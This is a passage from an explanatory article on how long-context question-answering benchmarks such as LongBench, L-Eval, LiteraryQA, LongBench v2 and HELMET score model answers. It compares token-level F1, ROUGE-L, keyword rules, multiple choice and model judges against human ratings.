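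ROUGE-L shares F1's other faults. If an output contains the gold answer in order plus *k* other words, *L* equals *g* and the length penalty is the same as for F1. "John Smith" still scores 0.40, and "doctor" still scores 0 against "physician". LongBench's code also passes English text to the ROUGE library without first lowercasing it or removing articles and punctuation, so differences that F1 ignores can reduce ROUGE-L. The code splits Chinese text with jieba before scoring it.

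LongBench uses ROUGE-L mostly for summaries, where the risk is instead that a bad answer can score too high, because two long texts about the same subject share many words by chance. Soleimani and colleagues examined this with news questions whose gold answers average 175 words. Both the gold answer and the model's answer were passages from the article, so the researchers could measure how much their positions overlapped. F1 reached 40% for pairs of passages that did not overlap at all, and a manual check of such pairs found no significant similarity in meaning.

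One of their examples concerns the disarmament of the Basque group Eta, with the question "How did we get here?" The gold answer describes a series of ceasefires. The model chose a passage about the group's founding under Franco, which scored 30% on F1 and 24% on ROUGE-L. Soleimani and colleagues found ROUGE-L less prone to inflated scores than F1, since long sequences of words in the same order are rarer than shared words. But 24% is still high for the wrong passage, given that LongBench's published summarisation scores are mostly between 15 and 30.

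They also chose passages at random, which gave an average F1 of about 40. This result looks worse than it is because the passages were 512 tokens long and the articles averaged 877 words, so many passages included part of the right answer. The experiment still shows that a system may score 40 on a long answer without understanding the question.

Edit similarity, LongBench's metric for code, is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the model's line and the real one. It gives sensible partial credit when a model misspells a variable name. But small changes can alter what code does, and different code can do the same thing:

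| Real next line | Output | Same effect? | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if x > 0:` | `if x < 0:` | no | 0.89 |
| `total += price` | `total = total + price` | yes, for ordinary numbers | 0.74 |

Extra characters lower the score by the same formula as extra words in F1, with *g* and *k* now counting characters. LongBench limits this by scoring only one line. To skip comments, its program takes the first line that contains no backtick, `#` or `//`, but in Python `//` means whole-number division. If the right answer is `mid = n // 2` and the model writes exactly that, the program skips the line and scores the next one, or gives 0 if there isn't one.

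Wordiness can lower scores even on the synthetic tasks, for which LongBench lists exact match as the metric. The scoring code finds every number in the output and calculates the share that equal the gold number. "Paragraph 12" scores 1, but "Of the 30 paragraphs, the best match is Paragraph 12" scores 0.50. Llama2-7B's published score of 2.1 on PassageCount also shows partial credit, because it is equivalent to about 4.2 correct items out of 200, which would be impossible if each item scored either 0 or 1.

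The copy of the code on Hugging Face contains another loose version of exact match, `qa_em_score`. It gives full credit if the cleaned output contains the cleaned gold answer, or the reverse. "The answer to the question is Paris" therefore scores 1 against the gold answer "Paris", which is an improvement on F1. But the function compares characters instead of whole words, so "unknown" scores 1 against the gold answer "no", and so does an empty output. A rule of this kind could explain why Fang and colleagues often reported a higher average exact match than average F1.

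### What token-level F1 does well

Token-level F1 suits SQuAD, the task Rajpurkar and colleagues used it for. Every SQuAD answer is a continuous span of the paragraph, and Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that such answers are easier to evaluate than free text. Annotators were told to select the smallest span that answers the question. Systems also had to select a span, so they couldn't add an introduction or rephrase the answer. About half of the answers were names, dates or other numbers.

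Partial credit is valuable in that setting because people often disagree about where an answer begins and ends. Human answers to SQuAD questions scored 86.8 on F1 and 77.0 on exact match. The disagreements were mostly about inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" in one answer and "movement of the monsoon trough" in another. This pair scores 0.67 on F1 and 0 on exact match. In a similar example from Stanford's *Default Final Project Handout (SQuAD Track)*, "Einstein" also scores 0.67 on F1 and 0 on exact match when the gold answer is "Albert Einstein".

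Calculating F1 also takes little compute and requires no model or human rater. Anyone with the same outputs, gold answers and code will get the same score, and a reader can check any item by hand in a few seconds.

These advantages explain why researchers still use F1 to compare two versions of one model. *Quasar* makes a similar case, calling F1 far from perfect but suggesting that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful. If both versions phrase their answers alike, they lose about the same share of credit to extra words, and the version with better reading comprehension should still score higher.

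A model's F1 can rise even when it answers fewer questions correctly, if a change to the model also shortens its answers. Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions with three-word gold answers, and its wrong answers share no words with the gold answers. It answers 60 questions correctly but adds nine extra words to each correct answer, so its F1 is 24. After a researcher compresses the model's memory, it answers only 50 correctly but adds only four extra words to each, and its F1 rises to 30.

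## Evidence on whether F1 agrees with human judgment

Bai and colleagues warned that F1 and ROUGE-L may underrate wordy models on LongBench, but they didn't measure how much this distorts comparisons. They mention a possible remedy, a model judge (a language model that decides whether an answer is correct), but warn that judges can be expensive to run and have their own biases.

### Human ratings in L-Eval

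An, Gong and colleagues (2023) made the first measurement on long inputs in *L-Eval*, a suite of 20 tasks with inputs of roughly 3,000 to 200,000 tokens. They tested seven models on 85 open-ended questions about 12 long documents. Three PhD students who study long-context models rated every answer from 1 (totally unhelpful) to 5 (close to human or better), which makes 255 ratings per model. Each model answered once with the ordinary prompt and once with an added request for an answer as long as the gold answer, such as a 50-word summary.

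| Model | Human rating, ordinary prompt | F1, ordinary prompt | Human rating, length given | F1, length given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-100k | 3.08 | 15.31 | 4.04 | 26.39 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 3.00 | 20.60 | 3.58 | 27.99 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-4k | 2.89 | 20.06 | 3.30 | 26.05 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 2.31 | 13.62 | 3.15 | 26.10 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 1.86 | 14.29 | 2.96 | 24.26 |
| Vicuna-7b-16k | 1.84 | 14.69 | 2.21 | 16.25 |
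| LongChat-7b-16k | 1.72 | 13.25 | 2.28 | 17.12 |

An and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models. A pair agrees if the metric and the raters put the same model higher. If there are no ties,

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Seven models make 21 pairs. With the ordinary prompt, the F1 and human rankings differ on five of them. F1 ranks Claude below both versions of GPT-3.5, Llama2-13b below both Llama2-7b and Vicuna, and Llama2-7b below Vicuna. The other 16 pairs match, so tau is (16 − 5)/21 = 0.52. With the length instruction, the rankings differ on only two pairs, and tau rises to 0.81.

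For ROUGE-L, the same calculation gives a tau of 0.71 with the ordinary prompt and 0.81 with the length instruction, although An and colleagues describe a rise from 0.5 to 0.8. With GPT-4 as the judge, tau is 0.95 with the ordinary prompt (one pair is tied) and 1 with the length instruction.

F1's tau of 0.52 is weak evidence that it agrees with human judgment, because a random ordering of seven models would reach 0.52 or more about 7% of the time. Weak evidence of agreement doesn't show that there is none, so An and colleagues go too far in concluding that every automatic metric except the GPT-4 judge failed to correlate with human judgment.

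F1 can badly understate the difference between two models even when it ranks them correctly. With the length instruction, Claude led Llama2-7b by only 2.1 points of F1, but the raters put the two models more than a full level apart.

The length instruction also raised the human ratings of all seven models. Claude received the top rating 120 times out of 255, up from 29. Some of the rise in F1 therefore reflects answers that people found better, perhaps because they were more to the point.

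### What a length instruction changes

An and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on whole tasks, with GPT-4 as the judge. They gave GPT-4 the question and the gold answer but not the document, which was too long for it. GPT-4 then compared each model's answer with one from GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k. A win rate of 50 means the two were equally good. One task was Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches that the model answers from Wikipedia articles. "Extra words" in the table is the average difference in length between the model's answer and the gold answer.

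| Model and prompt | Natural Questions: F1 | Win rate | Extra words | NarrativeQA: F1 | Win rate | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-100k | 9.84 | 56.19 | 135 | 10.39 | 68.96 | 127 |
| Claude-100k, length given | 57.76 | 51.00 | 1 | 19.09 | 57.77 | 0 |
| ChatGLM2-32k | 31.45 | 33.71 | 3 | 12.24 | 34.67 | 74 |
| ChatGLM2-32k, length given | 37.94 | 33.71 | −1 | 14.00 | 34.52 | −2 |
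| Llama2-13b-chat | 8.29 | 38.99 | 90 | 7.20 | 30.69 | 130 |
| Llama2-13b-chat, length given | 35.43 | 41.07 | 6 | 13.48 | 45.07 | 14 |

With the ordinary prompt, ChatGLM2 had more than three times Claude's F1 on Natural Questions but still lost clearly when GPT-4 judged the answers. ChatGLM2 happened to write answers of about the right length, while Claude added 135 words on average. Telling Claude the length raised its F1 by 48 points, but its win rate fell by five points. With only 104 questions, that is a fall of about five questions and may be chance. It may also reflect a preference for longer answers, a known bias of model judges, although An and colleagues instructed GPT-4 not to reward details missing from the gold answer. Either way, the win rates are no evidence that Claude had become much better at finding answers.

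When the instruction gave both models the length, Claude also led on F1, by 57.76 to 37.94, so F1 then agreed with the judge about which model was better.

One objection to stating the gold answer's length in the prompt is that it gives the model a clue. If the question is "Who inherited the estate?" and the prompt asks for one word, the answer is unlikely to be "his niece and her husband". If the prompt asks for 12 words in answer to a yes-or-no question, the gold answer probably contains a qualification. The test also becomes less realistic, because real users rarely know how long the right answer is. An and colleagues reply that a long-context test should reward accurate content more than accurate length, and that users can easily adjust the length by prompting.

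The win rates give some idea of how much the clue helped. On Natural Questions, ChatGLM2's win rate didn't change and Claude's fell, so the clue probably explains little of Claude's gain in F1. On NarrativeQA, Llama2-13b's win rate rose by 14 points. The model may have benefited from the clue, or it may have written more focused answers because it had to shorten them by over a hundred words.

A general request for brevity avoids most of this problem because it is the same for every question, but it can still have a large effect on F1. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, with three answering prompts. Average F1 was 18.7 with one published prompt, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with a prompt that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole 34-point swing to wordiness,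 although F1 scores alone can't rule out some change in the number of correct answers. The swing is larger than most differences between the models that researchers compare.

### Faulty gold answers in NarrativeQA

The discussion so far has assumed that the gold answers are correct. An and colleagues found that many questions in earlier long-text datasets were unanswerable. They used Claude to flag suspicious questions, then corrected or removed them by hand. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) examines NarrativeQA, which is also one of LongBench's datasets, in much more detail.

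NarrativeQA's annotators wrote its questions and answers from summaries, but a model has to answer from the full text. If the summary belongs to a different text, the questions are unanswerable. Bonomo and colleagues checked all 177 books in the test set and found eight such mismatches, which affected 320 questions. They removed these books, all film scripts, 20 plays and 11 works that weren't narratives. The 320 questions are 3% of the original 10,557 in the test set, so a random sample of 200, the number in LongBench, would typically contain about six of them.

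Many of the remaining books contained web formatting, licence notices and other text that wasn't part of the story. Removing it shortened them by about 3,000 tokens on average. Bonomo and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Haiku check each question and both of its gold answers against the summary. The faults included:

- a question about why a new ship came from Liverpool, when the summary describes a new crew;
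- a question about how a character leaves Oxford, with "All of the undergraduate students" as one of its gold answers;
- a question about a fictional sun, with the name misspelled as "Centarus" in both gold answers.

Claude changed the question or answer in 1,608 (38%) of the 4,223 remaining items. The true share of faulty items is lower, because many of the changes only reworded something acceptable. Two of the researchers also examined 583 original items from 20 books. They appear to have accepted 80% to 85% of the questions and 75% to 87% of the gold answers. But they judged grammar and spelling as well as facts, so a rejected answer wasn't necessarily wrong.

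The same two people judged at least 95% of the corrections accurate when Claude had changed only the question or only the answers, but 65% when it had changed both. The final LiteraryQA dataset therefore excludes all 308 items in which both were changed. With duplicates also removed, it has 3,785 test questions about 138 books.

A faulty gold answer can help or hurt a model. The scoring program compares each response with two gold answers and keeps the higher score, so the wrong gold answer about Oxford doesn't lower the score of a model that correctly says "on a train". But it would give full marks to a model that answered "All of the undergraduate students". The misspelling of the sun's name is worse because it appears in both gold answers, and a model that wrote "Proxima Centaurus" got no credit.

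These are errors in the data, and correcting the gold answer fixes them. Other failures come from the metric. When asked what had happened to Anne's mother, a model answered that she "died when Anne was young". The gold answers, "Dead" and "She is dead", were correct, but the model's answer scored 0 on both exact match and ROUGE-L.

Corrections by a language model can also introduce bias. On the 138 books, Claude 3.5 Haiku's F1 rose from 24.8 with the original questions to 28.2 with the corrected ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's fell from 26.1 to 25.7. Bonomo and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a sign of cleaner data. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the corrections, so the new gold answers may just be closer to its style.

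### How each metric ranked the models on LiteraryQA

To compare metrics with human ratings, Bonomo and colleagues drew 500 questions from NarrativeQA and 500 from LiteraryQA and collected answers from seven models. Two of the researchers rated all 7,000 answers from 1 to 5, first using only the gold answers and then using the book's summary as well. Their ratings agreed closely, with a tau of about 0.8.

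The next table gives the tau between each metric's ranking of the seven models and the human ranking. METEOR is an older overlap score that also matches synonyms and different forms of a word. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. Prometheus 2 is a small open model trained to act as a judge.

| Metric | NarrativeQA | LiteraryQA | 95% interval, LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
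| Exact match | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.43 |
| Token-level F1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.39 |
| METEOR | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.14 to 0.81 |
| BERTScore | −0.05 | 0.07 | −0.24 to 0.43 |
| Prometheus 2, gold answers only | 0.22 | 0.45 | −0.05 to 0.88 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gold answers only | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.14 to 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1, gold answers only | 0.35 | 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.71 |
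| Prometheus 2, with summary | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.98 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with summary | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1, with summary | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.20 to 0.90 |

F1's ranking was almost unrelated to the human one on both datasets. Correcting faulty gold answers raised its tau only from 0.03 to 0.06. This suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the metric itself, not from those faulty answers.

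METEOR's better result suggests that synonyms and word forms are part of the problem. Length is also part of it. Bonomo and colleagues grouped Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers by how much their length differed from that of the gold answers. F1 scores were high when the difference was small and low when it was large, while METEOR and Prometheus 2 scores stayed fairly stable.

The judges agreed more with people when they could read the summary, probably because a question about a novel can have several good answers and the dataset has only one or two gold answers for each. Bonomo and colleagues say that all the judges did better on the corrected data, but two of the six results in the table were slightly worse.

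The intervals are very wide because the ranking covers only seven models. The results can't show which judge is best or rule out modest agreement between F1 and people. They also come from two raters who had designed the dataset.

F1 agreed with human judgment much better in L-Eval, where its tau was 0.52 even with the ordinary prompt. One likely reason is that L-Eval's models differed more in ability. Their average human ratings ranged from 1.72 to 3.08, while Prometheus 2's scores for the seven models on LiteraryQA ranged from 2.84 to 3.30. When models are that close, differences in phrasing can easily decide their order. NExtLong-8B, an open model, had the highest F1 of the seven (40.6) and the lowest Prometheus 2 score. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked sixth on F1 (28.2) but first on Prometheus 2's scores.

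### Agreement on single answers

L-Eval and LiteraryQA measured system-level agreement, meaning they averaged each model's scores before comparing the rankings. Item-level agreement measures whether the metric's score for each answer matches a person's judgment. A metric can score many individual answers wrongly and still rank models well if the errors affect every model about equally.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of knowledge about obscure subjects, the judge GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with human annotators on about 8% of answers. Some errors cancelled out, so the share of answers marked fully correct differed between the judge and the annotators by only 1.4 points on average. Both ranked the four models in the same order.

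*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang et al., 2025) measured how well F1 agrees with human judgment of individual answers on four datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which are both in LongBench. It used the ordinary short versions, so the results concern answer scoring, not the difficulty of long inputs. Eight open models answered the questions after reasoning step by step. Two of the researchers then marked answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect, with one person judging each answer.

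Of the 200 questions, 39 (almost 20%) had to be discarded because the gold answer was wrong. At that error rate, a model that answers every question correctly can score well below 100, and a judge that relies on the gold answer will make the same mistakes as F1. The remaining 161 questions, with 1,288 answers, show how well the metrics work when the gold answers are right.

Ho and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which here is 1 if the metric's verdicts always match the human ones and about 0 if they are unrelated. They set the F1 threshold for a correct answer at 0.5. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1, 0.65 for the worst of the three judges and 0.85 for the best, Qwen 2.5 72B. The best F1 threshold they tried, 0.3, raised the correlation for F1 only to 0.45.

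F1's correlation with human judgment also depended on which model wrote the answers, ranging from 0.24 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 often disagreed with human judgment when a model answered in a whole sentence. For example, one model answered a question about the number of field goals with "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made." This is correct, but it scores 0 because it shares no word with the gold answer, "2".

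Even the best judge did poorly on questions about people's jobs, where its correlation with human verdicts was only 0.35. For example, it accepted "hip hop artist" when the gold answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", but the human marked it wrong. F1 would give that answer partial credit, which is arguably fairer than either verdict.

F1 can also agree poorly with human judgment on spoken questions and in languages other than English. *VākQA* (2026), a dataset of spoken questions in Telugu, found correlations with human ratings below 0.5 for both exact match and F1, and better results for model judges.

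### Where F1 ranks systems acceptably

F1 is more dependable when the answers being compared have a similar form. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured how much worse systems that search for evidence do when users spread a question over several turns. In one of its two settings, the average loss was 4.1 points by F1 and 3.8 by a model judge. Across combinations of model, dataset and search method, the F1 and judge losses correlated at 0.94 and 0.96 in the two settings. F1 may have scored many individual answers wrongly, but it did so in much the same way whether or not the question was spread over several turns.

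*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) found something similar when it compared models given a full long text with models given retrieved extracts. A GPT-5 judge gave higher scores than F1 but ranked the conditions in the same order. F1 was less reliable for the size of the differences. On answerable questions, it showed a smaller gap between full text and retrieval than the judge did, because it penalised Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for explaining their yes-or-no answers.

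Overlap scores also agree better with human judgment when answers consist mostly of names. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, ROUGE-L and two other overlap scores had system-level correlations above 0.85 with human judgments of correctness for text questions. The paper attributes this to the many names in the answers. Model judges still did better, especially on single answers. For items in short lists, *ListQA* (2026) found that a judge agreed with human graders only modestly more than a ROUGE threshold did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.79 for the judge and 0.74 for the threshold.

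*MemRR* (November 2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, recommends F1 for concrete answers such as amounts, dates and names, and reports a judge's score alongside F1.

Short gold answers are not enough, however, if the models write full sentences. Ho and colleagues' results include two pairs of related models, each with a smaller and a larger version. The table compares these models' F1 scores with the grades from the Qwen 2.5 judge, which graded every answer that wasn't an exact match.

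| Model | HotpotQA: F1 | HotpotQA: judge | 2WikiMultihopQA: F1 | 2WikiMultihopQA: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 | 75.5 | 26.5 | 46.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26.1 | 84.6 | 25.3 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 56.9 | 82.4 | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 55.0 | 91.5 | 48.0 | 78.5 |

On HotpotQA, the smaller model in both pairs had the higher F1, but the larger one scored about nine points higher under the judge. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the two Qwen models were level on F1 but 18 points apart under the judge. The larger models had fewer exact matches in all four comparisons, so they probably added more words to their correct answers.

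Researchers who use LongBench to compare two versions of a model can't assume that F1 is reliable just because the versions are related. Comparing the versions' average output lengths would show whether wordiness could explain a difference in F1.

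## Multiple choice, keyword rules and model judges as replacements for F1

Token-level F1 penalizes correct answers for extra words and gives partial credit to wrong ones. To avoid this, later benchmarks check for the most important words, offer a fixed set of answers, or use a language model to judge the output.

### Keyword rules

Yuan, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *LV-Eval*, kept F1 but put a check in front of it. Their example has the gold answer "Attention is all you need". The output "CNN is all you need" names the wrong thing but shares four of the five words, so its F1 is 0.80. "Attention matters" names the right thing and scores 0.29. Their rule works as follows:

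1. Before any testing, annotators mark the keywords in each gold answer. Two people did this for 955 answers in one day.
2. The program calculates the share of the keywords that appear in the output. If the share isn't above 0.4 for English or 0.2 for Chinese, the score is 0.
3. Otherwise, the program ignores uninformative words such as "the" and "of" and calculates F1 on the rest.

To make the list of ignored words, Yuan and colleagues took the 100 words in two models' outputs that most often matched a gold answer, then picked out the uninformative ones by hand.

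In the flood-defence example, the gold answer is "Regional Water Board". Suppose the annotator marks "Water" as the keyword and the ignored words include "it" and "was". The output "It was the Regional Water Board" contains the keyword, so it passes the check. Its score then rises from 0.75 to 1 because it matches the gold answer once the ignored words are removed. "Regional Electricity Board" lacks the keyword, so its score falls from 0.67 to 0.

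A simpler rule scores an output 1 if it contains the gold answer and 0 if it doesn't. Yen and colleagues use it in HELMET for short factual questions, including those from HotpotQA. The rule requires no annotation, and extra words don't lower the score. The table compares the three rules.

| Output | Correct? | F1 | LV-Eval's rule | Gold answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was the Regional Water Board | yes | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1 |
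| Regional Electricity Board | no | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0 |
| The Water Board for the region | yes | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The Regional Water Board or the City Council | no, undecided | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Not the Regional Water Board | no | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1 |

The simple test rewards a model for listing several candidates. An output that named every organisation in the audit would get full marks. LV-Eval's rule still computes F1 as its last step, so long lists lose credit, but correct answers that include an ordinary explanation lose credit too.

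Neither rule recognises a correct answer worded differently from the gold answer. LV-Eval's rule can even lower the score of such an answer. If the gold answer is "family physician" and the keyword is "physician", "family doctor" falls from an F1 of 0.50 to 0. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) names paraphrased answers as a source of error in recall measures based on word overlap, and the keyword check is such a measure.

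The threshold also gives credit to some wrong answers. If all three parts of "14 March 2019" are keywords, "14 March 2018" contains two of them and keeps its score of 0.67. When there are two keywords, an English answer needs only one of them to keep its score.

Yuan and colleagues tested their rule on answers to questions about Chinese texts of different lengths. The answers came from ChatGLM3-6B-32k, an open model with a 32,000-token window.

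| | 16,000 characters | 256,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of the text that fits in the window | 100% | 12.5% |
| F1 | 66.49 | 26.43 |
| F1 with the keyword check | 57.67 | 15.45 |
| F1 with the keyword check and ignored words | 51.21 | 8.38 |

If the evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, the model receives it in only about an eighth of the longest items. Yuan and colleagues also replaced names and phrases throughout the texts, so the model could rarely answer from memory. An F1 of 26.43 is therefore suspiciously high. The full rule lowers the score by 23% at the shortest length and by 68% at the longest. This pattern makes sense if the rule mainly removes undeserved credit, because such credit makes up more of the score when the model rarely receives the evidence.

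But a score below 12.5 doesn't prove that the rule is accurate. A Chinese token often covers more than one character, so the window may have held more than an eighth of the text. The test has no human verdicts to compare with the scores. Yuan and colleagues also write that they marked no keywords for this dataset because its answers are already concise, so it is unclear what the keyword check looked for.

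### Multiple choice in LongBench v2

In a multiple-choice test, the model receives the text, a question and several options, and a program extracts the letter it chooses. Synonyms and extra words don't affect the score as long as the program finds the letter.

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) made all 503 questions in *LongBench v2* multiple choice. Several of them had also built the original LongBench, which relies heavily on F1 and ROUGE-L, but they now considered both metrics unreliable. They also decided against model judges, which they described as costly and possibly biased. LongBench v2 is entirely in English, and it has no summarisation tasks because a summary can't be given as a multiple-choice answer.

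The texts range from 8,000 to 2 million words, with a median of 54,000. The team recruited 97 annotators to write the questions. They uploaded documents they had read or used themselves, wrote four options for each question and recorded the evidence for the answer. The guidelines ruled out simple retrieval, counting large numbers, specialist knowledge and artificially awkward questions. Annotators earned 100 yuan for each accepted question, plus up to 50 yuan for length and up to 50 yuan for difficulty.

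Three fast models then tried each question, and if all three were right, the annotator had to revise it. Next, a human reviewer tried it using a search tool, and if the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the question also went back for revision. In a final check of 70 questions, the researchers found 68 completely correct and estimated an error rate of about 3%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

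The human score of 53.7% also comes from the reviewers' answers. The paper's conclusion gives it as 50.1%, but that is GPT-4o's score. Reviewers could give up after 15 minutes, and did so on 8% of the questions. Reading a text of median length at 250 words a minute takes more than three and a half hours, so they must have relied on searching and skimming. The score therefore measures what people can find out in a few minutes, and is weak evidence of how well they would answer after reading the whole text.

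The paper also reports that people scored 100% on "easy" questions and 25.1% on "hard" ones. This split is partly circular because a question counts as hard only if the reviewer couldn't solve it within ten minutes and at least two of the three models got it wrong.

The next table shows results for some of the models tested in late 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since. The "reasoning requested" column gives scores for prompts with an instruction to think step by step before answering.

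| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reasoning requested | Without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 57.7 | 56.2 | not reported |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 50.1 | 51.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 44.3 | 46.1 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0 | 46.7 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 39.4 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.0 | 30.4 | 25.8 |

OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering even with the ordinary prompt, scored four points above the human reviewers. This is weak evidence that it understood the texts better than people do, because the reviewers had very little time and a score near 50% on 503 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points either way.

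Multiple choice suits models that reason before answering. With the second prompt, the model can write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before a separate request for the final letter. On the original LongBench, the same model could reach a 32-token output limit before giving its answer.

### Guessing and clues in the options

A model that guesses at random among four options scores about 25%. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its accuracy is

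*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*a* − 0.25)/0.75.

By this formula, GPT-4o answered 33% of LongBench v2 questions correctly without guessing, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 7%. This is a much wider relative gap than the one between their raw scores of 50.1 and 30.0. The formula is approximate because models rarely guess at random among all four options. A model that can rule out two options has an even chance of guessing correctly between the others.

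The correct option in LongBench v2 is C for about 30% of the questions and A for about 19%. A program that always answered C would therefore beat the 25% expected from random guessing and score about as well as Llama-3.1-8B. Shuffling the options so that each letter is correct equally often would remove this advantage.

GPT-4o scored 33.1% when it received the questions and options without the text. Random guessing on 503 questions would almost never produce a score that high. The effect was strongest for questions about single documents, where GPT-4o scored 40.0% without the text and 48.6% with it. Bai and colleagues suggest that models had probably seen some of the documents in training. The options could also reveal some answers, for example if the correct one is more detailed or plausible than the others. The test without the text can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does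 show that not all of GPT-4o's 48.6% is evidence of long-context ability.

Options also help a model find the evidence. To answer an open question about the colour of a dress, the model has to work out which scene matters, but if the options are green, blue, red and white, it can look for each colour. Retrieval systems benefit in the same way. When Bai and colleagues tested retrieval on LongBench v2, they searched with the question and the options together. Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher with about 32,000 tokens of retrieved excerpts than with the ordinary 128,000-token input, although GPT-4o did slightly worse.

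Multiple choice reduces the influence of wording but doesn't remove it, because a model must still give a valid option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to do so on 14.9% of the questions when the prompt requested reasoning. The way the evaluator treats these outputs affects the comparison with GPT-4o, which gave almost no invalid answers:

| Treatment of invalid outputs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
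| Count them as wrong | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Give each one 25% credit, as for a guess | 50.4 | 51.3 |
| Leave them out | 54.9 | 51.4 |

Bai and colleagues report the first two versions and conclude that invalid outputs don't affect their findings. That is true of most models, but here, which model is ahead depends on how invalid outputs are counted. Leaving them out probably overstates accuracy, since a model may refuse the questions it is most likely to get wrong. The share of invalid outputs should therefore appear next to the accuracy.

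### The same novels in two formats

InfiniteBench has open questions (En.QA) and multiple-choice questions (En.MC) about the same set of English novels. Kimi-Chat led GPT-4 by 72.49 to 67.25 on multiple choice but trailed it by 16.52 to 22.22 on open questions, possibly because its open answers were longer or less like the gold answers. Kimi-Chat's larger context window doesn't explain the reversal, because seeing more of each novel should have helped on both tasks. But the two tasks use different questions, and Kimi-Chat's lead on En.MC is only 12 answers, which could be chance.

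Claude 2 and YaRN-Mistral look almost equally poor on En.QA, where they scored 11.97 and 9.55. On En.MC, Claude 2 scored 62.88, while YaRN-Mistral's 27.95 is close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues asked their annotators to make the options challenging, but an option can still reveal an answer that the model wouldn't have thought of. Some of the 35-point gap may therefore reflect Claude 2's skill at eliminating options, but part of it is probably a real difference in reading that the F1 scores didn't show.

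Two versions of GPT-4o offer a cleaner comparison because both answered the same questions in each format. When Yen and colleagues gave no worked examples, the August 2024 version scored far below the May version on En.QA but slightly above it on En.MC. The August version probably wasn't much worse at reading novels and instead gave answers in a form that the overlap score penalised.

However, En.MC is the less realistic test of whether a model can answer questions about a contract, because users seldom supply four possible answers and guarantee that one is right. A model with a high En.MC score might still answer wrongly, or not at all, when it has no options to choose from.

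### How HELMET uses a model judge

A model judge can score answers in free text and recognise a correct answer in different words. HELMET's judge is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. For questions from NarrativeQA, it receives the question, the gold answer and the model's output, but not the book. It gives a fluency grade of 0 for incoherent or repetitive text and 1 for fluent text, and a correctness grade on this scale:

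- 0: incorrect
- 1: partly correct
- 2: correct but not fully relevant
- 3: correct and relevant

The program multiplies the two grades and converts the result to a scale of 0 to 100, so a fluent answer gets 0, 33, 67 or 100. If the gold answer is "She is dead" and a model writes that Anne's mother "died when Anne was young", F1 is 0, but the judge can give full marks.

The scale has a milder form of F1's length penalty, because irrelevant additions can lower a correct answer's grade from 3 to 2. The average is also ambiguous, since a model scores 67 if all its answers are correct but contain irrelevant material, or if two-thirds are perfect and the rest are wrong. Readers would be able to distinguish these cases if the frequency of each grade were published.

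A single grade would be too crude for a summary of a whole novel, so the judge breaks the comparison into smaller decisions:

1. GPT-4o splits the gold summary into separate factual claims.
2. It checks whether the model's summary supports each claim. The share of supported claims is the recall.
3. It checks whether the gold summary supports each sentence of the model's summary. The share of supported sentences is the precision.
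4. The program takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall and multiplies it by a fluency grade of 0 or 1.

If the model's summary supports eight of the 20 claims in the gold summary, recall is 0.40. If the gold summary supports seven of the model's ten sentences, precision is 0.70. The harmonic mean is 0.51, so the final score is 51, or 0 if the model's summary is incoherent. The formula is the same as for token-level F1, but it counts claims and sentences instead of words.

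This changes the results considerably. The table shows scores for InfiniteBench's novel summaries with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Judge-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.5 | 29.2 |
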